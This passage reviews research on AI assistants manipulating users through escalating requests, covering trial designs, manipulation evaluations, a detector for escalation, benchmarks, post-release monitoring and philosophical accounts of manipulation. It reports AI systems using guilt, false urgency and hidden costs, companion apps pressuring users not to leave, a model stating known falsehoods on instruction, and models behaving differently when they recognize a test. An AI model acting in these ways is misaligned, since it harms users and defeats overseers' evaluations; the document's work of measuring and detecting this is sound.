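The upload should be the main outcome, because people can type yes without following through. An upload is harder to fake than a typed answer, but people could still fake one, so the researchers should ask at the end whether the document was genuine. People seem to answer that kind of question honestly. Zhan and colleagues could check 61 people's statements about whether they had given a chatbot false information, and 57 (93%) matched the records.

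The answer a week later helps show whether people endorse what they did. If the graded sequence raises uploads by 8 points but those extra people regret it, the sequence got them to do something they didn't endorse. The researchers should count, out of everyone assigned to each group, how many uploaded the statement and would do so again. Comparing regret only among people who uploaded would bias the result, because the sequence affects who uploads.

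Some people won't answer the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues followed up their second experiment, they analyzed the 872 people who returned according to their original group assignments, but found signs that returning depended on the group and on what people believed after the chat. Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who didn't return. If only half of the people with a certain age, education and first response come back, each one who does counts twice. This works only if the recorded characteristics explain who returns, so the researchers should also report the worst-case bounds.

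### Keeping the assistant's wording constant

A language model rarely writes the same message twice, so it might phrase the target request more warmly for people who had just shared their pay. Researchers then couldn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the warmer wording. They can avoid this by writing every request and explanation in advance and using the model only to acknowledge what people say. The chatbot in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) worked this way, asking all participants identical questions and using GPT-4o to acknowledge their answers.

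The acknowledgements can still differ between the groups. A model may respond with sympathy to "I owe 9,000 on two credit cards" but not to a message about the color of a chart. The researchers can limit acknowledgements to one short sentence, forbid praise and further requests, and use the same version of the model throughout. Raters who don't know which group a message came from can then check whether the tone differed, using the same kind of coding that evaluators use for manipulative cues.

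A single target request is also a weak basis for general conclusions, because a request involving bank statements may be unusual. The researchers could write ten target requests of similar difficulty and use each equally often in every group. In Jordan's experiment on models, the effect varied so much between requests that adding new ones improved precision more than repeating the old ones.

Fresh and Shin point out that tight scripts make conversations easier to compare but less like conversations. An assistant that chose its own words would be closer to a commercial product. A trial of such an assistant could still compare whole versions fairly, but it couldn't show whether the requests or the changing phrasing caused any difference between them. It makes sense to run the scripted trial first and then repeat the graded and information-only versions with an unscripted assistant.

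### Consent, debriefing and preregistration

Participants can't know the full purpose in advance, because people who know that a study is about escalating requests will watch for them. Zhan and colleagues told participants only that the study was about their experience talking to a chatbot. After the study, the researchers explained its real purpose and let people withdraw their data. They also ran the models on university servers, so no personal information went to an outside company. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the purpose beforehand, replaced private details with pseudonyms and offered to delete people's data.

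The budget trial needs less deception than either of those studies. The consent form can truthfully say that the assistant may ask for personal information, that people may refuse any request, and that their pay doesn't depend on their answers. It would leave out only the comparison between versions. This warning might make people more cautious, and Acquisti and colleagues found that raising privacy concerns first changed the effect of question order. Every group would read the same form, so the warning wouldn't bias the comparison. But the result might not apply to people who hadn't been warned.

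The researchers only need to know whether someone tried to send her bank statements, so the web page can record that she selected a file and pressed send, then discard the file before it leaves her computer. This is a small deception, because she believes she sent the file, and the researchers have to tell her afterwards.

The timing of that explanation is the hardest ethical question in the design. If the researchers explain everything immediately, people's answers a week later will reflect the explanation as well as the chat. If they wait, some people may spend a week worrying about a bank statement that has already been discarded. As a compromise, the researchers could tell everyone at the end of the chat that the file was discarded, and explain the purpose of the study after the follow-up. People who choose not to return would get the full explanation by email.

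Letting people withdraw their data can also bias the comparison, because those who feel tricked are more likely to withdraw and there may be more of them in the graded group. The researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group and include them in the worst-case bounds. If 2% withdraw from each of two groups, the bounds widen by 4 percentage points.

Preregistration matters because this design leaves many choices open. In the dropout example, the same data gave an effect of 8 points or 1.7 points, depending on how the researchers handled the people who left. Before recruiting anyone, they should publish the scripts, the model version, the main contrast and outcome, the number of participants and the rule for people who leave. They should also say what result would count against the hypothesis. With 610 people per group, it could be a confidence interval for the main contrast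 lying entirely below 8 points.

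## How can model evaluations look for it before and after release?

Current evaluations measure how often an assistant uses manipulative language and how much people change after talking to it. They don't measure whether one request makes people more likely to grant the next. An evaluation could look for escalation by listing each request an assistant makes in a conversation and the user's answer. That would show how often the assistant escalates, but only tests with real people can show whether escalating works.

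### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions change (its efficacy). Manipulative cues are features of a message, such as false urgency, that bypass a person's reasoning.

Nine experiments with 10,101 people covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each person first gave an opinion on a policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read information cards that favored one side. The others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns while it argued for one side.

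In half of the chats, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the other half, it had only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

A model judge then searched the policy conversations for cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had been given only a goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

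| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
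| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The "switched" rows include only people who started on the other side. In health, more people switched when the model was instructed to manipulate them than when it had only a goal. In finance, the instruction strengthened the existing preference of 49% of people, compared with 42% when the model had only a goal.

People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

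The petition result is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because most of the six-point gap in signatures may reflect changed opinions, with little change in how readily people act on them. Each person saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it supported the side the model or the cards had promoted. The chats moved more people to that side than the cards did, so more people could give a signature that counted. If nobody who started on the promoted side left it, about 52% of the people who ended up there signed after talking to the manipulating model, compared with 49% after reading the cards.

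The differences between countries are another reason to measure beliefs and actions separately. In health and policy, participants in India were more likely to act than those elsewhere, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These rates may not apply to Google's newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A sequence that nobody varied

The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list did not include escalating commitment, and the judge counted cues in each reply separately, so an assistant that made five polite requests, each larger than the last, could score zero.

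In the policy experiments, the researchers asked people to sign a petition, asked the signers to write a short statement of support, and then asked for a donation. This sequence closely resembles foot-in-the-door, but the order was the same for everyone, so the study can't separate the effect of signing from how much people cared about the policy.

The researchers could easily have turned this into a test by giving a random half of the participants only the donation request. With 3,603 people in the policy experiments and about 14% of them donating, the comparison could have detected a difference in donation rates of roughly three percentage points. But it would have measured only the effect of requests made on the study's web pages, because the chatbot itself never asked for a signature or money.

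### A detector for whole conversations

To notice escalation, an evaluator has to look at all of an assistant's requests together. A detector could do this in four steps:

1. **Extract the requests.** List everything the assistant asks the user to do, give or allow. Leave out offers that cost the user nothing, such as drafting an email.
2. **Rate their size.** Score each request from 0 to 10 for the money, time and privacy it would cost and how hard it would be to undo.
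3. **Record the answers.** Note whether the user agreed, refused or ignored the request, and whether she followed through if the log shows it.
4. **Look for four patterns.** These are rising size, appeals to earlier agreement, repeated asking after a refusal, and late disclosure of a cost.

In the second step, if the judge is shown that a request came last, it may rate the request as larger for that reason, and the detector would then report escalation created by the judge's bias. The judge should therefore see the requests in random order, each rewritten to make sense on its own.

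Suppose a woman asks the assistant in a running app to help her prepare for her first race. Over 26 messages, the assistant makes six requests of her.

| Message | Request | Size | Answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Choose a race | 1 | Yes | |
| 9 | Accept a daily reminder | 2 | Yes | |
| 15 | Share her location during every run | 5 | No | |
| 17 | Share her location for one week | 4 | Yes | Asks again after a refusal |
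| 24 | Start a free coaching trial, since she has committed to the race | 6 | Yes | Appeals to earlier agreement |
| 26 | Enter her card details, because the trial turns into a $15 monthly plan | 8 | Yes | Reveals a cost after the yes |

To score rising size, compare every pair of requests and count how often the later one is larger:

rise = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

Statisticians call this Kendall's tau. It runs from −1, when every request is smaller than the one before, to 1, when every request is larger. The six requests here make 15 pairs, and only the pair of location requests goes from larger to smaller, so the score is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. If the order were random, a score that high would occur less than 1% of the time. Three requests in random order have a one in six chance of scoring 1, so the detector should probably ignore conversations with fewer than five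 requests.

Each of the other three scores is the fraction of opportunities the assistant took. It asked again after the only refusal it received, appealed to earlier agreement in one of the five requests that followed a yes, and revealed a cost after one of the five yeses.

Adding the four scores together would be a mistake, because they can move in opposite directions. The second location request is a small door-in-the-face sequence, which lowers the score for rising size but matches the pattern for repeated asking. An assistant that used only door-in-the-face could pressure people and still have a strongly negative score for rising size.

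Researchers also need to test a detector on assistants known to misbehave. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) built such assistants by altering the internal activity of three open models so that the models gave harmful support to people in distress, and tested them over 20 turns. These assistants don't make escalating requests, but researchers could build ones that do and check whether the detector distinguishes them from the unaltered models.

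A good detector should give similar results when a request is reworded. *HRGuard* (2026) offers a way to check this with 1,000 five-turn dialogues, half in the original wording and half paraphrased. In these dialogues, people ask an agent for help with manipulating someone or recognizing manipulation, so they would test a different kind of influence. The same pairing would work for requests made by an assistant.

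### Tutors, forms and other false alarms

A language tutor asks for a word, then a sentence, then a two-minute recording. An assistant helping with a visa application asks for a name first and bank statements near the end. Both would score high on a measure of how much requests grow, even though the learner wants harder exercises and the applicant needs the documents to get a visa.

The other patterns can be innocent too. Someone trying to quit smoking may have asked the assistant to remind her of her promise. An assistant should ask again about chest pain if the user dismisses the first question. It may also reveal a cost late because it has only just found the price on a hotel's website.

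To help separate these cases, evaluators could also record whether the user asked for the activity, whether the assistant described the later steps at the start, and whether the user or the company benefits if the user agrees. In the running example, the woman asked for help with a race, and nobody told her that it would lead to a monthly payment. Evaluators would still have to judge separately whether that makes the sequence manipulative.

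Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if the behavior were rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains the escalation evaluators are looking for, and the detector catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

That is far too low for judging any single conversation. Evaluators could still use the detector to compare two versions of an assistant if people use both for the same things, because tutoring and form-filling would then raise both scores by about the same amount.

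### What the benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks in this area test for dark patterns, which are design features that steer people against their own interests. DarkBench, from 2025, covers six kinds, including sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking, and sneaking, in which the model changes or adds something the user didn't ask for. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. But DarkBench tests only single turns, so it can't detect effects that depend on a sequence of requests.

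Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 kinds of desirable and harmful behavior in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

Each model has six conversations per behavior. That is enough to compare models on averages across hundreds of behaviors, but far too few to estimate how often one model shows a particular behavior. If a model escalated in two of six conversations, its true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 75%.

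Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept proposals for new measures from outside researchers, so someone could submit one for escalating requests. However, six turns would leave little room for the requests to escalate. The running example took 26 messages to reach the payment, and an assistant that had to make six requests in six replies would hardly resemble one in a real conversation.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring compliance. In one part of the benchmark, a model makes an everyday request of a simulated person, such as asking for a lift to the airport, and is scored on how well it persuades them to agree. The model makes the same request throughout, so the benchmark measures persistence and skill at persuasion, but not the effect of one request on another.

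### Do model judges agree with people?

All of these evaluations rely on model judges, whose measured accuracy depends heavily on which cases researchers use to check them. The judge in the DeepMind study was right in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of difficult ones, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

People don't agree on the difficult cases either. Akbulut and colleagues compared labels on a small sample using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. The judge's accuracy of 57.3% therefore reflects the difficulty of defining the cues as much as the judge's ability.

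False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8% rate. In synthetic dialogues where the model simply helped someone reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies. The false alarm rate may be higher for persuasive replies, because vigorous but fair argument is easier to mistake for manipulation.

In ImpactBench, the majority of experts agreed with the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce agreement in about half of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.67. Two of the *AI Watchdog* researchers independently checked 150 replies for dark patterns and agreed on 90.7% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.78. Their task was easier, because the dark patterns were scripted and both researchers had worked from the same definitions.

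These results favor asking a judge narrow questions. Anyone can check the transcript to answer "Did the assistant mention the monthly price before the user agreed to the trial?", while experts and laypeople disagree on questions like "Was the assistant manipulative?" Evaluators should check each of the detector's four steps separately, since a judge may be good at finding requests and poor at rating their size.

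### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Most benchmarks also use a language model to play the user, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But the simulated user can change how the assistant behaves. In the DeepMind study, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies to simulated users when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both rates are more than twice those with real people.

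Akbulut and colleagues think the difference arose because simulated people behave differently from real ones. They gave each simulated person a set level of expertise and resistance. They also note that they could prompt the model to act more aggressively because there was no real person to protect, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. Either way, rates from simulated conversations are a poor estimate of what real users will see.

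Simulated users are even less reliable for measuring whether persuasion works. Han and colleagues tested this with debates from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. When their judge read the original debates, it scored a successful debate as more persuasive than an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. When a simulated person rewrote the poster's last message, that rate fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge could recognize a real person's change of mind, but the simulated people often didn't change their minds when the real ones had.

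Han and colleagues also had five people hold 50 conversations with a model, then repeated those conversations with simulated versions of those people. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 and 4.77 out of 9, but the scores for matched conversations had a correlation of only about 0.45. A simulation can therefore match the average score without identifying which conversations persuade.

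The choice of simulator can also affect rankings. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models manage other people's emotions, used two simulators from different companies, and each gave a higher score to its own company's model. The rankings still correlated with people's preferences, at 0.82 for one simulator and 0.70 for the other.

A simulated person in a test of sequential compliance needs to respond to an earlier request as a real person would. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* tested this with the 1966 soap experiment. Its basic agents showed no effect and often refused the home inventory over privacy concerns. The researchers then added components that made the agents imagine the visit and reflect on what kind of person they were. With all of these components, 55.6% of the agents agreed to the inventory after answering the first survey, compared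 with 52.8% of the women in the original experiment.

That match is limited evidence because the researchers knew the result they were aiming for, and a component that makes agents think about their self-image builds in one of the disputed explanations for the effect. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment. A better test would be to try a new sequence of requests on simulated people first and then on real people.

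*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes a test in which another agent did a model a favor before asking it for something costly. The model agreed every time when its instructions described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when they described it as skeptical. The favor made no difference in either case. A simulated user with a fixed personality could respond to an assistant's requests in the same way, and an evaluator would then find no sequential effect, however strong it is in people.

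Bose also looked for the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it. Earlier investment raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but it made practically no difference to the model under any condition. The sunk cost effect differs from consistency pressure, but both depend on people giving weight to what they have already done.

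Simulated users therefore seem adequate for a first check on whether an assistant escalates, but they can't yet replace people in measuring the effects of that escalation.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

The system cards that companies publish with new models now cover manipulation, but mostly as something a malicious user might do to others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a test of whether the model can run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold.

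Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top to be distinguished, and because the targets were simulated. The second reason is serious, since simulated people are poor predictors of how persuasion affects real people.

Another finding on the same card may matter more for ordinary users. Compared with recent Claude models, Mythos 5.1 more often follows a company's instructions to state things it knows are false if it considers the harm small. A shop could perhaps use this to have its assistant falsely claim that an offer ends tonight, which is one of the eight cues in the DeepMind study.

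In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) listed harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) had added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework the previous September, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) says it tests its models for such risks using evaluations like those of Akbulut and colleagues.

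A running app that gradually talks users into a monthly plan would fall well below thresholds like these. The harm to each person is small, nobody is misusing the model in the usual sense, and the effect would show up only across many conversations. Evaluators are more likely to find it after release.

### Monitoring after release

A company can run a detector on its own logs without anyone reading the conversations. For the woman with the running app, the company would need to keep only the six sizes, her answers and the patterns, and could delete the text. It could then publish totals for large groups of users. The detector should score each conversation before combining the results, because group summaries like those Sharma and colleagues used would obscure the sequence of requests within a conversation.

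Users can also have their own monitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that checks a chat for dark patterns and shows a barking cartoon dog when it detects one. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot used ten scripted dark patterns, each followed by a choice.

| Type of warning | Choices that followed the chatbot's suggestion |
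|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Immediate, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the easily dismissed warning lowered compliance significantly. The experiment doesn't show how much the dark patterns raised compliance, because no participants faced the same choices without them. It also provides no evidence about sequential effects, because the dark patterns came at fixed points and the monitor assessed each exchange separately.

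Participants could report a suspicious message at any point, yet 80% never reported a dark pattern. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss most dark patterns.

A company can measure how an assistant's requests affect people by randomly assigning users to slightly different versions of it. One version might give the full price before asking the user to agree, or never repeat a request after a refusal. Testing a more careful version avoids most of the ethical difficulty, because no user is treated worse than they would have been without the test.

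These experiments need many users. If 4% of people currently accept a paid plan, detecting a fall to 3.8% takes about 147,000 people in each group, which is a lot for a university but not for a popular app. The company should keep each account on one version, because an assistant with memory can carry a request over from one conversation to the next. It should also count how many people still have the plan two months later. If late disclosure produces more sales but no more subscribers after two months, most of the additional buyers probably regretted saying yes.

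Monitoring real use also helps because models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Bose had an open model, gpt-oss-120B, judge the length of a line after five scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. The model never followed them when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Two other models barely changed their behavior.

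An assistant that recognizes a manipulation test might make fewer escalating requests than it would with customers. Its written reasoning may not reveal this, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains.

Evaluators could compare the detector's scores before and after release. If an assistant repeats refused requests in 2% of test conversations and 6% of real ones, it may have recognized the tests, or real users may refuse different things. To find out which, evaluators could take real conversations, with permission, cut them off just after a refusal, and have the model write the next message. If it repeats the request in about 6% of these cases, the artificial test conversations caused the difference. If the rate stays near 2%, the model may still recognize the test, and evaluators would have to rely on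 logs of real conversations.

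## Which conversational patterns should count as manipulative?

A detector can count an assistant's requests, but people have to decide which sequences are wrong. Requests that gradually get bigger aren't manipulative in themselves, because teachers, therapists and visa forms all use them. They become manipulative when the assistant withholds something the user needs to know to decide, or when it uses her earlier answer to get her to agree to something that answer gives her no reason to accept. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but their main definitions classify several of the patterns below the same way. The definitions differ most on open pressure, such as asking again after a refusal.

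### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which relies on force or threats. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging. An earlier version of the entry also listed doing someone a small favor before making a request, so that they feel obliged to agree. A good account should cover such tactics without classifying ordinary influence as manipulative.

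One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Read literally, this excludes all ten tactics, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip, or to any of the others, still thinks about what to do. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence would include wearing a suit to a job interview.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a more careful version, in which manipulators use people's reasoning and interfere with it, causing those people to respond badly to the reasons they have. This version fits a chat better, because a user who accepts six requests in a row has usually thought about each one. It is harder to say which reasons matter, for example whether they include all the reasons that apply to her or only the ones she knows about.

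*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence on a person's decisions that exploits their vulnerabilities. This definition separates manipulation from coercion, because a threat works only if the person recognizes it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because some manipulation is obvious. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that, under this definition, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has behaved no better. Extending the definition to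 include attempts to hide an influence would cover the salesman, but not the father.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states. Examples include a false belief, or guilt in someone who has done nothing wrong. Nagging is difficult to fit into this account, because a teenager who asks for a phone every evening hasn't made her parents believe anything false.

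Noggle later extended the account to cover weakness of will, so that parents who give in against their better judgment also count as making a mistake. But parents may reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and then it is hard to say what mistake they have made.

On Klenk's own definition, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons to do so. Klenk first called this carelessness and now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested a lazy person rather than a clever schemer. The definition covers hidden tricks and open guilt trips. It also covers parents who distract a toddler to get her into a coat. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, so his definition helps identify manipulation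 but doesn't settle which cases to forbid.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tries eight definitions. For law and policy, he prefers one that covers influence that involves no lies or deception but doesn't respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." He admits that this definition is slightly too broad, since talking down to people is disrespectful without being manipulative, and that it still misses some cases.

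Under Sunstein's earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), a statement was manipulative if it did not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that plenty of harmless influence doesn't engage that capacity at all. Sunstein himself gives a good example, in which a girl cries because her mother won't come to her school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something from them that she ought to consider.

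Barnhill suggests that people who can't agree on a definition of manipulation should ask narrower questions, such as whether an influence is hidden, exploits a weakness, wears down self-control or fails to prompt reflection where the situation calls for it. This is probably the best approach for evaluators, who need to describe what is wrong with a conversation more than they need a theory of manipulation.

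### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a user's autonomy or ability to reason, caused by how an assistant influences her. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm. Outcome harm results from what the user then does, and it can follow from honest persuasion too. For example, an assistant might give a user sound reasons to eat better, and she might go on to develop an eating disorder.

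An unfair tactic can also lead to a good outcome. An assistant could use guilt to get someone to open a savings account that she badly needs, and she would still have a fair complaint about how it persuaded her.

El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. The same advice to track calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. A company can also examine an assistant's messages before release, when it has no outcomes to study. Akbulut and colleagues built their evaluation around this distinction, using propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

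El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow persuasion in small steps that people may not notice. However, their list of mechanisms has no entry for a sequence of requests, and nothing on it corresponds to foot-in-the-door or the low-ball. It does include anchoring, in which an extreme starting point makes a later figure seem moderate. This resembles part of door-in-the-face.

Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Most philosophers accept that a good enough purpose can justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend into not returning to an abusive partner. Few people would condemn this, although honest persuasion would have been better. Manipulation by an assistant trying to sell a monthly plan can rarely be justified this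 way.

### Seven patterns

The table applies the accounts to seven patterns. The column on deliberation combines Renzo's and Sunstein's views, and the last column gives the classification defended below.

| Pattern | Hidden influence? | Faulty mental state? | Indifferent to reasons? | Undermines deliberation? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded questions toward a disclosed goal | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
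| Graded requests toward a hidden goal | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| "You already agreed that" | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the earlier answer has no bearing on the request |
| Revealing a cost after agreement | Yes, until then | Yes | Usually | Yes | If the assistant could have mentioned it sooner |
| Opening with a request meant to be refused | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
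| Labeling the user ("you are someone who cares") | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | If the label is there to secure a yes |
| Asking again after a no | No | Sometimes | Usually | Disputed | If the no was clear and nothing has changed |

**Graded questions and requests.** A sequence of questions can lead to an undisclosed conclusion without being manipulative, as Socratic teaching shows. The tutor usually knows the answer and withholds it, but each of the student's replies is a step in the argument for that answer, and the student can check every step. In the running app described earlier, the sequence made the woman more likely to enter her card details, but choosing a race gave her no reason to do so.

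Stepwise therapy is closer to the foot-in-the-door technique. Someone who is afraid of dogs might look at a photograph, then watch a dog from across the street, then stroke one. The therapist relies on each success making the next step easier. The difference is that the patient came because she wanted to be able to stroke a dog, and the therapist described the steps at the start.

A company could test whether its assistant fits this example by having it say at the start that its free running plan leads to an offer of paid coaching. If far fewer people then accepted the coaching, many of those who accepted it before probably did so because the assistant had hidden its goal.

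Ordinary forms are harder to classify. Ilany-Tzur and Fink found that a financial company got 35% more sign-ups when it asked the most private questions last. An applicant knows what the form is for, and the company may need all the answers. But if the company chose the order only because more people finished, without caring whether the order helped them decide, the form is also manipulative under Klenk's definition. This seems a mild case, and the company could fix it by listing all the questions on the first page.

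**"You already agreed that."** An assistant should often bring up what a user has said. For example, it should remember her nut allergy when it suggests a recipe, because the allergy is a reason to avoid dishes with nuts. But if she has said that she entered a race, that is at best a weak reason for her to start a coaching trial.

Motivational interviewing, a counseling method, falls between these cases. The counselor asks people for their own reasons to make a change, such as drinking less, and repeats those reasons to them. This may well draw on people's wish to be consistent, but the reasons are their own and concern the change they are considering. But counselors choose which remarks to repeat, and a counselor who repeated only those that favored a treatment sold by the clinic would be much harder to defend.

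**Revealing a cost after agreement.** Sunstein describes a seller who advertises an airline ticket as "just $199" although fees bring it to $299. He calls this deception without a lie. His preferred definition of manipulation excludes deception, so it would also exclude many low-balls, but only because they count as deception, which is no better.

An assistant that discovers a resort fee after the user has agreed to a hotel has done nothing wrong if it discloses the fee immediately and treats the booking as undecided. It should ask whether the user still wants the room at the new price, not whether it can go ahead as agreed. This matters even for modest fees, because the low-ball technique works best when the added cost is small.

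**Opening with a request meant to be refused.** In a deliberate door-in-the-face sequence, the requester opens with a request they expect the user to refuse, then makes a smaller one. The requester gives up nothing, but the user may feel that she owes something in return. On Noggle's account, that feeling is a clear case of a faulty mental state. By contrast, a doctor who urges a patient to quit smoking and then settles for fewer cigarettes makes a real concession, because the doctor hoped the patient would quit.

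Researchers can rarely tell from a single transcript whether an assistant's first offer was sincere, but they might be able to tell from the company's records. If almost nobody accepts the annual plan, and the company keeps it as the opening offer because more people then take the monthly one, the company is offering the annual plan so that people will refuse it.

**Labeling the user.** "You are someone who cares about animals" may be true, and a coach or a friend might say it with no further purpose. It becomes suspect when a donation request follows, because the user can't easily refuse without seeming to contradict the compliment, and the compliment is no evidence that the charity is a good one. Klenk's definition suggests a useful test, which is whether the assistant would have said the same thing if it had nothing to ask for. Evaluators could check this by comparing how often the assistant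 describes users this way just before a request with how often it does so elsewhere. The rate elsewhere may be high, since assistants already flatter users a great deal.

The accounts disagree most about whether asking again after someone says no is manipulative. Repetition is visible, so it doesn't fit Susser and colleagues' definition. Sunstein writes that he doesn't consider pressure manipulation, although he counts some guilt trips, which also work by pressure. Noggle would include repetition if it wears people down until they act against their own judgment.

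Klenk's approach gives the most convincing answer. Asking again gives the user new information if the price has dropped since she declined, but if nothing has changed, it offers no new reason and only makes her refuse twice. A goodbye is an especially clear refusal because the user has declined to continue the conversation.

### When the user says goodbye

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner often earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye.

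| App | Goodbyes that got a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average over the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion as physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that an app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

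De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
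| Companion would suffer | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

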